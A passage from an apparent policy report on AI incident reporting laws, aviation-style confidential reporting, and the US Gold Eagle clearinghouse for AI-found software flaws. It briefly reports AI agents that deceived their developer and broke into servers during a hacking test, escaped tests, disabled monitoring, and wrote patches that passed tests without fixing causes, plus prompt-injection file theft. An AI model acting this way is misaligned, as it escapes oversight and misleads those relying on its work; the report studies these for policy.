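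Information sharing ranked sixth in cost-effectiveness, behind a library of security guidance, testing specifications, incident response plans, a risk framework for AI agents, and studies of how an AI system might attack the computers it runs on. A small team could write most of these without competitors' permission. Information sharing probably ranked lower because it only works if rival companies and several agencies keep contributing for years. It and the risk framework for agents were still the only items in the top ten on both lists.

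Only 14 people scored the items, so inviting a few different people could have moved an item several places. Gekker and colleagues also merged some closely related items and discuss information and incident sharing together, so the two ranks may not refer to exactly the same project. The experts gave their views before the Hugging Face intrusion and might have rated sharing as even more important after it.

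A high rank for sharing also does not imply support for any of the new bodies. Gekker and colleagues favor a dedicated organization, but they also say the field should build on existing security institutions and develop something new only where AI makes it necessary. An AI group inside an existing center could meet both conditions.

### Learning from aviation's near misses

People who want companies to report AI failures often point to aviation. On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

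The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, began a confidential reporting program in 1975. Pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which does not regulate airlines or pilots, took over the program the following year. NASA still runs the program, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the FAA pays for it.

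A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts read it and may call the sender with questions. If the hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. They then remove the identifying details and return the part of the form with the sender's name. They can also add the account, without those details, to a public database.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who send them, except when a report concerns an accident or a crime. It may still learn of a violation in another way and put it on the pilot's record. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the license if all of these conditions hold:

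- The violation was unintentional.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days.

This is a stronger incentive than anything in the 2015 Act. A pilot who doesn't report a mistake gives up protection against a penalty for it, while a company that doesn't share information is no worse off under the Act. In the example of the two firms, a similar incentive would reward each firm for sharing, whether or not the other did.

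The first problem with the aviation comparison is who makes the report. The FAA's promise protects individuals, but companies usually hold the information about AI incidents, and their lawyers decide what to disclose. An AI reporting system could accept accounts from individual engineers, but they would need protection from their employers. The 2024 proposal for an early-warning office noted that many AI employees had signed nondisclosure agreements and had no whistleblower protection.

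The government also has less to offer an AI company. The FAA can waive a penalty because it has the power to impose one, but no federal agency licenses AI models. The engineering firm fears that its clients will sue or leave, and no regulator can promise that they won't. The FAA's program does not protect pilots from private lawsuits either, but a pilot's greatest fear is often losing their license, which the FAA controls.

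Removing names from reports also works better in aviation than in AI. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft on similar routes, so an account of a misread instruction could come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a report about an agent that escaped during a particular type of test might identify the developer to anyone in the industry. Publishing the details of an AI incident can also do harm, because an attacker could use a working prompt as soon as it was published, whereas nobody can use an account of a misread chart to bring down another plane.

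For these reasons, the aviation model would suit companies that use AI better than companies that develop it. Many thousands of companies use AI, and most of their near misses are fairly ordinary. When the engineering firm's filter blocked the second leak, an employee could have described the event without naming the firm or copying the hidden line. Analysts who received 50 such accounts about the same assistant would have good evidence to show its developer.

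A neutral body would have to take NASA's role. The 2024 proposal suggested considering the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, because it is part of NIST and regulates nobody. MITRE is another possibility, since it already runs a program for aviation safety data and a forum for AI incidents. Either could start collecting reports without new penalties, but it would then have to rely on goodwill, as the ISACs do. To copy the FAA's bargain, the government would first need a penalty it could waive, which would most likely come from a law requiring companies to report incidents.

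## Laws that require incident reports, 2022 to 2026

In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires operators of essential services to report serious attacks to CISA. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes the move away from voluntary reporting to concerns that arose after major attacks, including those on the software company SolarWinds and the fuel company Colonial Pipeline. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, require frontier AI developers to report incidents.

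Three European Union laws require incident reports. The AI Act covers developers of the most capable models, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers companies that make software and hardware. NIS2 covers larger organizations in essential and other important industries, and because it is a directive, each member country has to write it into its own law. Britain's main rules date from 2018.

| Law and status in December 2026 | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidential? | Must the recipient pass anything on to others at risk? |
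|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (US); final rule under White House review | Critical infrastructure operators | Substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | CISA | Exempt from public-records requests | Yes, as anonymized warnings |
| SB 53 (California), in force; RAISE Act (New York), from January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incident" | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. New York: 72 hours | California: Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency. New York: an office in the Department of Financial Services | California exempts reports from public-records requests | California: no, only a yearly summary |
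| AI Act (EU), rules for the most capable models; in force | Developers of those models | "Serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | European AI Office | Yes | No, though it may share with some foreign regulators |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU); reporting since September 11, 2026 | Makers of software and hardware sold in the EU | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | First warning in 24 hours, details in 72 | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Yes, with limits on who sees it | Yes, to response teams where the product is sold; the maker must also tell affected users |
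| NIS2 (EU); in force through national laws | Larger organizations in essential and important industries | Significant incident | First warning in 24 hours, details in 72 | National response team or regulator | Mostly; authorities may inform the public | Yes, where appropriate, to other affected countries and ENISA |
| 2018 network security rules (UK); in force | Essential services and some digital services | Significant disruption to the service | 72 hours | The industry's regulator | Mostly; authorities may inform the public | Only to the National Cyber Security Centre |

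All these laws give a government information about incidents. That information protects other organizations only if someone works out what they can learn from it and tells them, so the last column matters more than the deadlines.

### Which AI incidents count

CIRCIA's reporting requirements are not yet in effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it, and sent the final version to the White House on October 1, 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still pending on November 10 and that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

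Once the rule applies, the duty to report will depend on what the attack did to the victim, not on whether the attacker used AI. A hospital would have to report a serious break-in by an AI agent just like any other. But Congress excluded events that only threatened harm, so the engineering firm's blocked request would not count even if the firm ran a power plant.

California's threshold is much higher. The legal research site CounselStack reproduces the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

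- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk."

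A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a foreign government stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would therefore not have to report the theft.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the definition to the Hugging Face breach. Nobody died or was injured, which left only the fourth kind of incident. OpenAI's models had arguably deceived the company, and the test was meant to measure hacking skills, not to provoke deception. But it was hard to show that the breach materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. A California official reached the same conclusion, testifying at an August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. New York's law and the one Illinois passed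 in mid-2026 use an identical definition.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer has to judge how dangerous an incident was before it knows whether to report it, although the report is supposed to help others make that judgment. A second problem is that the duty applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, a collection of commentaries from LawAI, which also published Arnold and Llerena's article, notes that the public record does not show whether the model mainly responsible for the breach exceeded that threshold. As training becomes more efficient, the threshold will miss more of the models that could cause serious incidents.

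In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On November 18, the state published recommendations to expand incident reporting and let officials order the shutdown of a dangerous model (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). A federal law could supersede these proposals. The accounting firm KPMG warns that federal policy may override some state AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would displace the reporting rules of all three states.

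### A European definition written for something else

The AI Act's duty to report has a lower threshold, but its definition of a serious incident is awkward for general-purpose models. It covers incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular use, such as screening job applicants, and did not change it when they later added rules for general-purpose models.

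According to LawAI, only harm to property could plausibly apply in the Hugging Face case, and "property" in this context appears to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, then, OpenAI did not have to report the incident. The European Commission's guidelines and the voluntary code of practice that OpenAI signed are broader, though neither binds a court. The guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, and the code calls for a report when a model's involvement led to such a breach.

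It is also unclear whether the reporting duty covers a model that a developer uses only internally, because the AI Act mainly covers models on the European market. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was released to the public during the incident. LawAI argues that this model's involvement brought the whole incident under the Act, including the part played by a model OpenAI never meant to release. A breach involving only unreleased models might not have to be reported.

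OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suspects that the unclear definition is partly responsible. Developers might also report mainly incidents that are already public or soon will be, and two or three cases are too few to rule that out.

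The Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2 fit ordinary attacks better. If criminals used hidden instructions to steal files through an AI program sold in Europe, its maker would probably have to report the flaw within 24 hours of learning that someone was exploiting it. An assistant that runs entirely in the cloud may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, but its provider or a large customer could have to report under NIS2. NIS2 also counts incidents that could have caused severe disruption or considerable damage, even if they did not.

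The Cyber Resilience Act is harder to apply to an AI agent acting on its own, because it defines an exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used without permission. An agent that uses a flaw to break into a server and find the answers to a test has done so without permission, but it isn't obvious that either the agent or its developer is malicious. NIS2 avoids this problem because its reporting requirement depends on the harm to the victim, but member countries have adopted it unevenly. They had until October 2024 to pass their own versions, and in May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they had not fully done so.

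Britain's 2018 rules cover interruptions to services, such as a power cut or a failed hospital network, so a silent leak of contracts through an AI assistant would not have to be reported, even at a large utility. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, adds data centers and companies that manage other firms' computers, and shortens the first reporting deadline to 24 hours. It also requires these companies to notify customers who are likely to be harmed by an incident. Neither the 2018 rules nor the bill singles out frontier developers. Britain's AI Security Institute studies their models but depends on the developers' cooperation to learn about incidents.

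### Who sends the lesson on

The cybersecurity laws mostly provide for warnings, while the laws written for AI developers mostly do not.

CIRCIA has the most detailed requirements. When a report involves an ongoing threat or an unrepaired flaw, CISA must immediately look for indicators it can anonymize and send out with defensive measures. It must also share reports with other federal agencies within 24 hours and publish anonymized findings every quarter. This is roughly what a good ISAC would do about the engineering firm's leak, but it covers every industry.

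These instructions will achieve little without analysts. CISA's 2024 proposal covered more than 316,000 organizations, and the agency estimated that they would file over 200,000 reports by 2033. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that the agency was about to fill hundreds of vacancies in September, so its capacity may improve before the reports arrive.

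The agency's new voluntary reporting form, released in November 2026, gives some idea of what those analysts would receive. Mascellino writes that victims use it to report whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and that it describes the attacker's activity in the terms of MITRE's ATT&CK catalog. A victim of hidden instructions would have to fit the attack into one of these categories, and analysts looking for similar cases might then miss it. ATLAS, MITRE's catalog for AI attacks, would provide better terms.

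The Cyber Resilience Act spreads warnings in two ways. The response team that receives a report must forward it to its counterparts in every EU country where the product is sold. The maker must also tell affected users about the flaw and what they can do about it, and if it doesn't, the response team may tell them instead. The second would have helped the engineering firm most, because a warning would have come straight from the company whose assistant it used.

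But dozens of security specialists objected to an earlier draft of the law because it would have given many government offices details of unpatched flaws, which spies could steal or the governments could use themselves. The final version lets a response team delay forwarding a report for good security reasons.

California collects much less and passes on almost none of it. According to CounselStack's copy of the reporting section, a report must include only four things: the date, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Developers can choose to add details later. Officials may send a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. LawAI points out that officials have no power to send it to other developers exposed to the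 same failure.

If a developer reported that its model had learned to disable a common monitoring tool, California could tell its legislature but not other companies using that tool. LawAI recommends letting the state issue confidential alerts to such companies. The current reporting form doesn't require enough detail for companies to learn much more from an alert than that something had gone wrong.

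*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. A yearly summary may be enough for that, but it is far too slow to warn a company whose own model could fail in the same way next week. Even the 15-day limit for individual reports would allow an attack to spread widely. California could create part of the missing channel for sharing threat information through the playbook on AI and cybersecurity collaboration that its cybersecurity center must write by January 1, 2027 (CounselStack).

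The AI Office has no duty to warn other developers or their customers either. Its job is to supervise the companies that report, and when one reports an incident, the Office can ask another whether it has the same weakness. This might work well, but the AI Act lets the Office decide whether to do it.

Few figures on reports have been published, so it is hard to compare these laws by their results. California's first summary cannot appear before 2027. Cal OES runs the state's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* portal, where developers and members of the public can report in confidence. But Mission Local reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying." Because the reporting threshold is so high, a total of zero reports would not show whether developers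 had complied.

### What compulsion changes

In the earlier example of two firms, sharing a finding cost one firm 1 and was worth 4 to the other. A legal duty to report makes sharing the better choice if a firm expects to lose more than 1 in fines by keeping quiet. The main weakness of such a duty is that it depends on firms expecting to be caught. With a fine of 3, a firm has to believe that the regulator will discover more than one in three hidden incidents.

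Suppose the fine gets both firms to report, but the regulator shares nothing from the reports. Each firm has lost 1 and received nothing, so both are worse off than if neither had reported. They gain only if the regulator passes on more than a quarter of each finding's value. The example leaves out what the government itself learns from the reports, which may be valuable. But a law that only requires firms to report does not solve the problem that sharing centers were built to solve.

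AI incidents are also less likely to be discovered than many others. A stolen customer database often turns up for sale, but a model that misbehaves inside a developer's own systems may harm no one outside the company. SB 53's fines, at most $1 million per violation, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company would probably worry less about the fine than about its reputation or an employee who reports it.

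Even so, a legal requirement can make companies more willing to report failures honestly, because a company that reports one no longer looks unusually careless if its rivals must do the same. Support for some form of mandatory disclosure extends beyond advocates of heavy regulation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

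**Duplicate reports.** *CIRCIA Harmonization*, by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities, notes that a utility may have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. This takes time from the people trying to stop the attack, which is a good reason to share forms but not to drop the duty to report. Cairncross, the national cyber director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA's rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)). Under SB 53, California may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state as well. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for several kinds of report.

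CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting deadline starts running when an organization reasonably believes that a reportable incident has occurred, so its lawyers may advise engineers not to write down that belief too soon. Vague reporting triggers make this worse. LawAI proposes replacing California's triggers, which depend on judgments about catastrophic risk, with observable events, such as theft of an unreleased model's weights or a model's attack on another company. It would also require developers to maintain reasonable ways of detecting incidents, because developers who must report only what they discover otherwise have a reason not to look.

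The Frontier Model Forum worries that mandatory reports will discourage companies from confiding in one another. This is a serious concern, but legislators can reduce the risk by limiting how reports can be used against the companies that file them. Under CIRCIA, nobody can sue a company for filing a report or use the report as evidence in court, but a company loses these protections if it waits for CISA to subpoena the information. The European code of practice promises only that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests that the AI Office could also shield reporting companies from sanctions, as aviation regulators do.

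LawAI wants California to require reports of near misses and of anything else a developer considers important for public safety. That would provide useful early warnings, but a company could easily decide that an embarrassing event was unimportant. A legal duty suits events that are serious and easy to recognize, such as a model escaping from a test. A voluntary channel is still better for near misses, and NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act already provide one alongside compulsory reports.

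The two routes can therefore support each other if the people who receive the reports compare them. Arnold and Llerena would allow a company to send a brief notice while it is still dealing with an incident and a full report afterward. The notice could warn others within hours, and the full report could explain the cause to regulators and researchers. California currently requires something close to the brief notice, but its deadline is better suited to the full report.

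### When the developer, the victim and the regulator are in different countries

Suppose an American developer's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Spanish hospital through a flaw in a Canadian company's software. Under NIS2, the hospital would warn Spain's authorities within 24 hours. If the incident affected other EU countries, the authorities would inform those countries and ENISA. Because the Canadian company sells in Europe, it might also have to report the flaw under the Cyber Resilience Act and tell its users, depending on whether someone decides that a malicious actor was involved.

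The developer could have little duty to report, although it knows the most about the incident. In California, it would have to report only if the incident met the state's threshold. It would not have to report to the AI Office if the agent ran only on an unreleased model and the narrow reading of the AI Act prevailed. Where a duty applies, SB 53 and the AI Act direct the report to an authority. Neither specifically requires the developer to tell the hospital whose agent is in its systems, which is what the hospital most needs to know.

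Governments can share some of this information with each other. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and EU countries exchange confidential information with foreign regulators once they have agreed on how to protect it. Arnold and Llerena recommend that the United States make such an agreement, since the AI Office may soon hold reports on American companies that US officials have not seen. But the article refers to regulatory authorities, and no federal agency regulates AI models. CISA or the Commerce Department's CAISI would be the most useful recipient, and European lawyers would have to decide whether either qualifies. Britain, which is outside the EU, would need its own arrangement.

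One remedy is to base the duty to report on where the harm occurs. LawAI suggests requiring reports about internal models that have a substantial effect within the EU, although it doubts that current law extends that far. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. If each government defines serious harm differently, a developer whose agent causes harm in ten countries could have to file ten different reports. OpenAI has called for common global standards for incident reporting. These would reduce OpenAI's own reporting burden, but they would also let officials in different countries recognize that they were looking at the same incident.

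In the meantime, the developer's quickest course is to contact the victim and the response team in the victim's country. Response teams already exchange warnings about ordinary attacks across borders, so they would not need a new institution to pass this one on. An American developer could legally do this today, but the 2015 Act would not protect its report to a foreign government.

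## A government clearinghouse for flaws found by AI, 2026

Incident reporting laws mostly apply after an attack, but a report of a software flaw can arrive before an attack, while the maker still has time to fix the flaw. In 2026, AI models began producing such reports faster than people could handle them, and the US government launched the Gold Eagle clearinghouse to sort them.

### More flaws than people can fix

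Language models found under 20 percent of the software flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). This has changed the work of people who maintain open-source software, which is software whose code anyone can read and reuse. Many of these maintainers are volunteers. The reports they received from people using AI used to be mostly worthless, but many are now good, so maintainers can't safely ignore them.

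By mid-November 2026, public records listed more than 100,000 software flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, which implies that they are exploiting about twice as many.

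Large companies can use more staff and more AI to fix flaws. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Its customers still have to test and install the updates.

Open-source projects have less capacity. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, launched on April 7, 2026, gives companies and open-source groups access to Mythos, a model good at finding flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects and keeps a public ledger of them. The table shows how the ledger changed between September and November. The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), and most of the November figures come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026). The November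 count of flaws awaiting repair comes from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

| Anthropic's findings in open-source software | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to the maintainer, not yet marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
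| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |

Maintainers had fixed 217 of nearly 38,000 findings, or 0.6 percent, but that total includes flaws that nobody had reported to them. They had fixed about 4 percent of the roughly 5,100 that Anthropic had reported, excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports. That is still very low, though many of the reports were only weeks old. The ledger may also be out of date, since Anthropic did not update it between late May and about the start of September.

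Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, so it can't show how much the project has achieved overall. VulnCheck counted 442 CVE entries credited to Anthropic, of which attackers had exploited only two, either because the repairs came in time or because attackers had little use for those flaws.

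Checking the findings is also slow. By October, Anthropic's staff had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. That month the company began offering free, regular scans to open-source projects that sign up. VulnCheck objects that this service shifts the work of checking to the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. They had to read all 19 to decide this, though some may still describe ordinary bugs worth fixing.

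AI can also write repairs for flaws, but the results so far are mixed. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious and complicated flaws. They varied the instructions and sometimes let the model try again after a program had checked its work. A repair counted as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without accidentally changing the program's behavior. Few repairs passed. The models often fixed only some of the affected code, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Both companies have since released stronger models, and results on six difficult flaws are a poor guide to how well models repair routine ones. Still, a maintainer who accepts such a repair without reading it could wrongly believe that a dangerous flaw is gone.

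### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in consultation with the national cyber director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws so that participants don't all examine the same software. It also confirms that flaws are real, decides which to repair first and helps distribute the repairs.

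Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) identifies three groups in this plan. AI companies or others using their models look for flaws, software companies repair them, and operators of essential services install the repairs. The clearinghouse is more ambitious than CISA's automated exchange or the industry sharing centers because it includes the people who can remove the flaws.

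The order also deals with organizations that cannot do much with a warning. It has CISA help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. But the order provides no new money, so everything in it depends on funds Congress has already approved.

Another part of the order would give the government early warning of new models. The government develops a classified test of how well a model can carry out or support cyberattacks, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." A developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Industry representatives had argued that a longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump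 Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

The order partly fills a gap in the 2015 Act, which does not protect a general warning that a dangerous model is coming. Officials could test a model to learn what it can do, and a utility chosen as a trusted partner could use it to find flaws in its own systems before the release. But other utilities might hear nothing until then. The order also covers only hacking, not biological or other dangers.

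The order forbids officials to treat any of this as a licensing requirement. But in June the administration forced Anthropic to take Mythos and another model offline, citing security concerns, and relaxed the restriction weeks later, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A developer deciding whether to show officials an unreleased model may doubt that the arrangement is entirely voluntary.

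### One report's route through Gold Eagle

Suppose a bank's security team uses an AI model to examine a free software library that unpacks compressed files. The model finds that a specially made file can take over any computer that opens it. A hospital's records system and a water utility's control software contain the same library, but neither the hospital nor the utility knows this.

The White House (2026) announced on July 14 that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws. The table shows the route the bank's report would take, as far as officials have described it.

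| Step | What officials have described | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to examine | Participants coordinate their scans | Who chooses the software, and how |
| Intake | Reports come in through Gold Eagle and through VINCE, an older platform | How the two fit together |
| Validation | Software helps confirm that flaws are real | How much proof is enough |
| Removing duplicates | Software combines repeated reports | How it recognizes one flaw in two different descriptions |
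| Ranking | Engineers from government and industry decide what is most urgent | Their criteria |
| Telling the maker | CISA has a published procedure | Whether flaws found by AI get different deadlines |
| Repair | Government and industry engineers help | Who they are, and what makers have agreed to do |
| Telling operators | Officials were building a secure way to distribute information in July | Who hears, when, and in how much detail |

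The CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment) in 2020. On the center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, the bank's team would name the library and the version it tested, describe the flaw, and explain what an attacker needs to exploit it. It could also attach a file that demonstrates the attack. The team can use a pseudonym, but CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* warns that anonymous reporters are less able to take part in the discussion of a case.

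At the launch, Cybersecurity Dive described VINCE as the core of Gold Eagle, open to reports from anyone. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that in August, CISA described Gold Eagle as an additional source of reports that feeds VINCE, and told people with traditional reports to keep using VINCE directly. *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on September 17 CISA switched to VINCE-NT, a new version that it manages itself. Carnegie Mellon still runs the old version, but since November 17 anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to use VINCE-NT. Officials do not appear to have explained which platform now receives Gold Eagle's results.

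Paul Ruggiero, a spokesman for the Software Engineering Institute, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that VINCE would use automation and AI to analyze and rank reports before they reached the center's staff. Duplicates can be hard to recognize because reports may describe the same flaw differently. One team might report a flaw in a software library, while another reports that opening a certain attachment crashes a hospital's records system, without knowing that the library is to blame. If the clearinghouse connects the two reports, the library's maintainer has one problem to fix, and the hospital's supplier learns what causes the crash. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,654 in two months. Part of the rise may be due to better record keeping, but it suggests that people often find the same flaw more than once. Attackers using similar models could find it too.

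**Ranking.** Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, doubts that a central office can set priorities for everyone. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris notes that at least two of the four criteria in CISA's own directive on urgent updates depend on the organization. The flaw might be urgent for the bank because customers send it files all day. The water utility might open such a file only twice a year and be unable to stop its pumps to install an update. Gold Eagle could still tell both whether attackers are using the flaw and what they need to exploit it, then let each decide how quickly to act.

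Telling the makers about a flaw is the step that officials have documented best. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, staff record and analyze the flaw, work on a remedy with the maker, give users time to apply it, and then publish. According to CERT/CC's *For Vendors*, two people verify a newcomer's identity before linking that person's account to a software company. Otherwise, an impostor could learn how to attack a product that nobody has repaired. Companies then say in the shared case whether the flaw affects their products.

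Several companies need to work on the bank's report, because the library's maintainer can repair the library but not the products that contain it. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* cites a similar problem in 2021, when attackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging tool. Finding and fixing the affected software took months, and CyberScoop notes that few companies document the open-source code in their products. A clearinghouse can invite only the companies it knows are affected, so it would need lists of the components in each product to reach the rest.

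The water utility may be most likely to hear about the flaw from its industry's sharing center. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) says that the center takes part in Gold Eagle and will pass on relevant information as it becomes available. Members can also apply to join Gold Eagle directly. This division of work is sensible because the center already has relationships with utilities and knows which software they use, but it doesn't help utilities that belong to no center.

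Mayer Brown's lawyers ask how long information about a flaw would stay among participants, and whether software companies may tell customers outside the program. If participants get a fix early, a utility outside the program stays exposed without knowing it. But a public announcement also informs attackers, who can use AI to turn a flaw into a working attack within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The security company Mandiant said in March that fixes were arriving an average of seven days after attacks had become possible.

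Gold Eagle shares information about flaws that AI finds, which is different from sharing information about flaws in AI. VINCE's form has fields for a product and a version, as a CVE record does, so it is no better suited than a CVE record to describing the weakness in the engineering firm's assistant.

### Doubts about the design

Several specialists object to the Treasury's leading role. Alex Stamos, the security chief of Corridor, a company that secures AI-written code, told Cybersecurity Dive that Congress had given this work to CISA and that the administration should rebuild the agency instead. Moussouris added that researchers and software companies have trusted the CERT Coordination Center for decades and have no such relationship with the Treasury. In the Treasury's favor, large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, and K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) points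 to signs of an early focus on financial institutions. CISA and Carnegie Mellon also do much of the daily work. The Treasury's inexperience may therefore matter less in handling the bank's report than in deciding whether the bank or the water utility gets help first.

The shortage of analysts is a bigger problem. Moussouris said that the CERT Coordination Center could not afford enough staff, and Cybersecurity Dive warned that reports could wait weeks or months. Ruggiero proposes automation, which should help with sorting. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thinks worries about false reports are already somewhat outdated because companies have learned to filter them, but he seems too optimistic given the experience at curl. Software also can't do the slower work of persuading a reluctant company that its product has a flaw. CISA has meanwhile lost more experience.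 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee its work on software flaws, was leaving for a new job in November after nearly six years (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

Gold Eagle cannot force a company to repair a flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes its role as coordination. Lorenc still sees value in the government telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. A power to compel repairs would achieve little for open-source software, because an unpaid volunteer with 50 reports needs help more than orders. Moussouris wants the government to pay these volunteers and to consider making commercial companies legally liable for flaws in their software. Liability would address the greatest weakness of the voluntary approach, which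 is that a company with the staff to repair its product may prefer to have them work on new features.

A database of unrepaired flaws would also be useful to attackers. Moussouris warns that a single break-in could give an attacker the secrets of a thousand organizations. Officials said at the launch that they were designing the distribution system to prevent leaks, but they have given few details. The risk grows with the backlog, because attackers can use a flaw until everyone has repaired it. The best protection may therefore be to handle reports quickly and keep only the details needed for the next step.

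The NSA, which is involved in the clearinghouse, protects government systems but also gathers foreign intelligence, partly by getting into other people's computers. The order contains no promise that agencies will not use the flaws before the makers repair them. A foreign software company, or a researcher who dislikes that possibility, might prefer to report a flaw directly to the software's maker.

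Three industry projects also started at about the same time as Gold Eagle:

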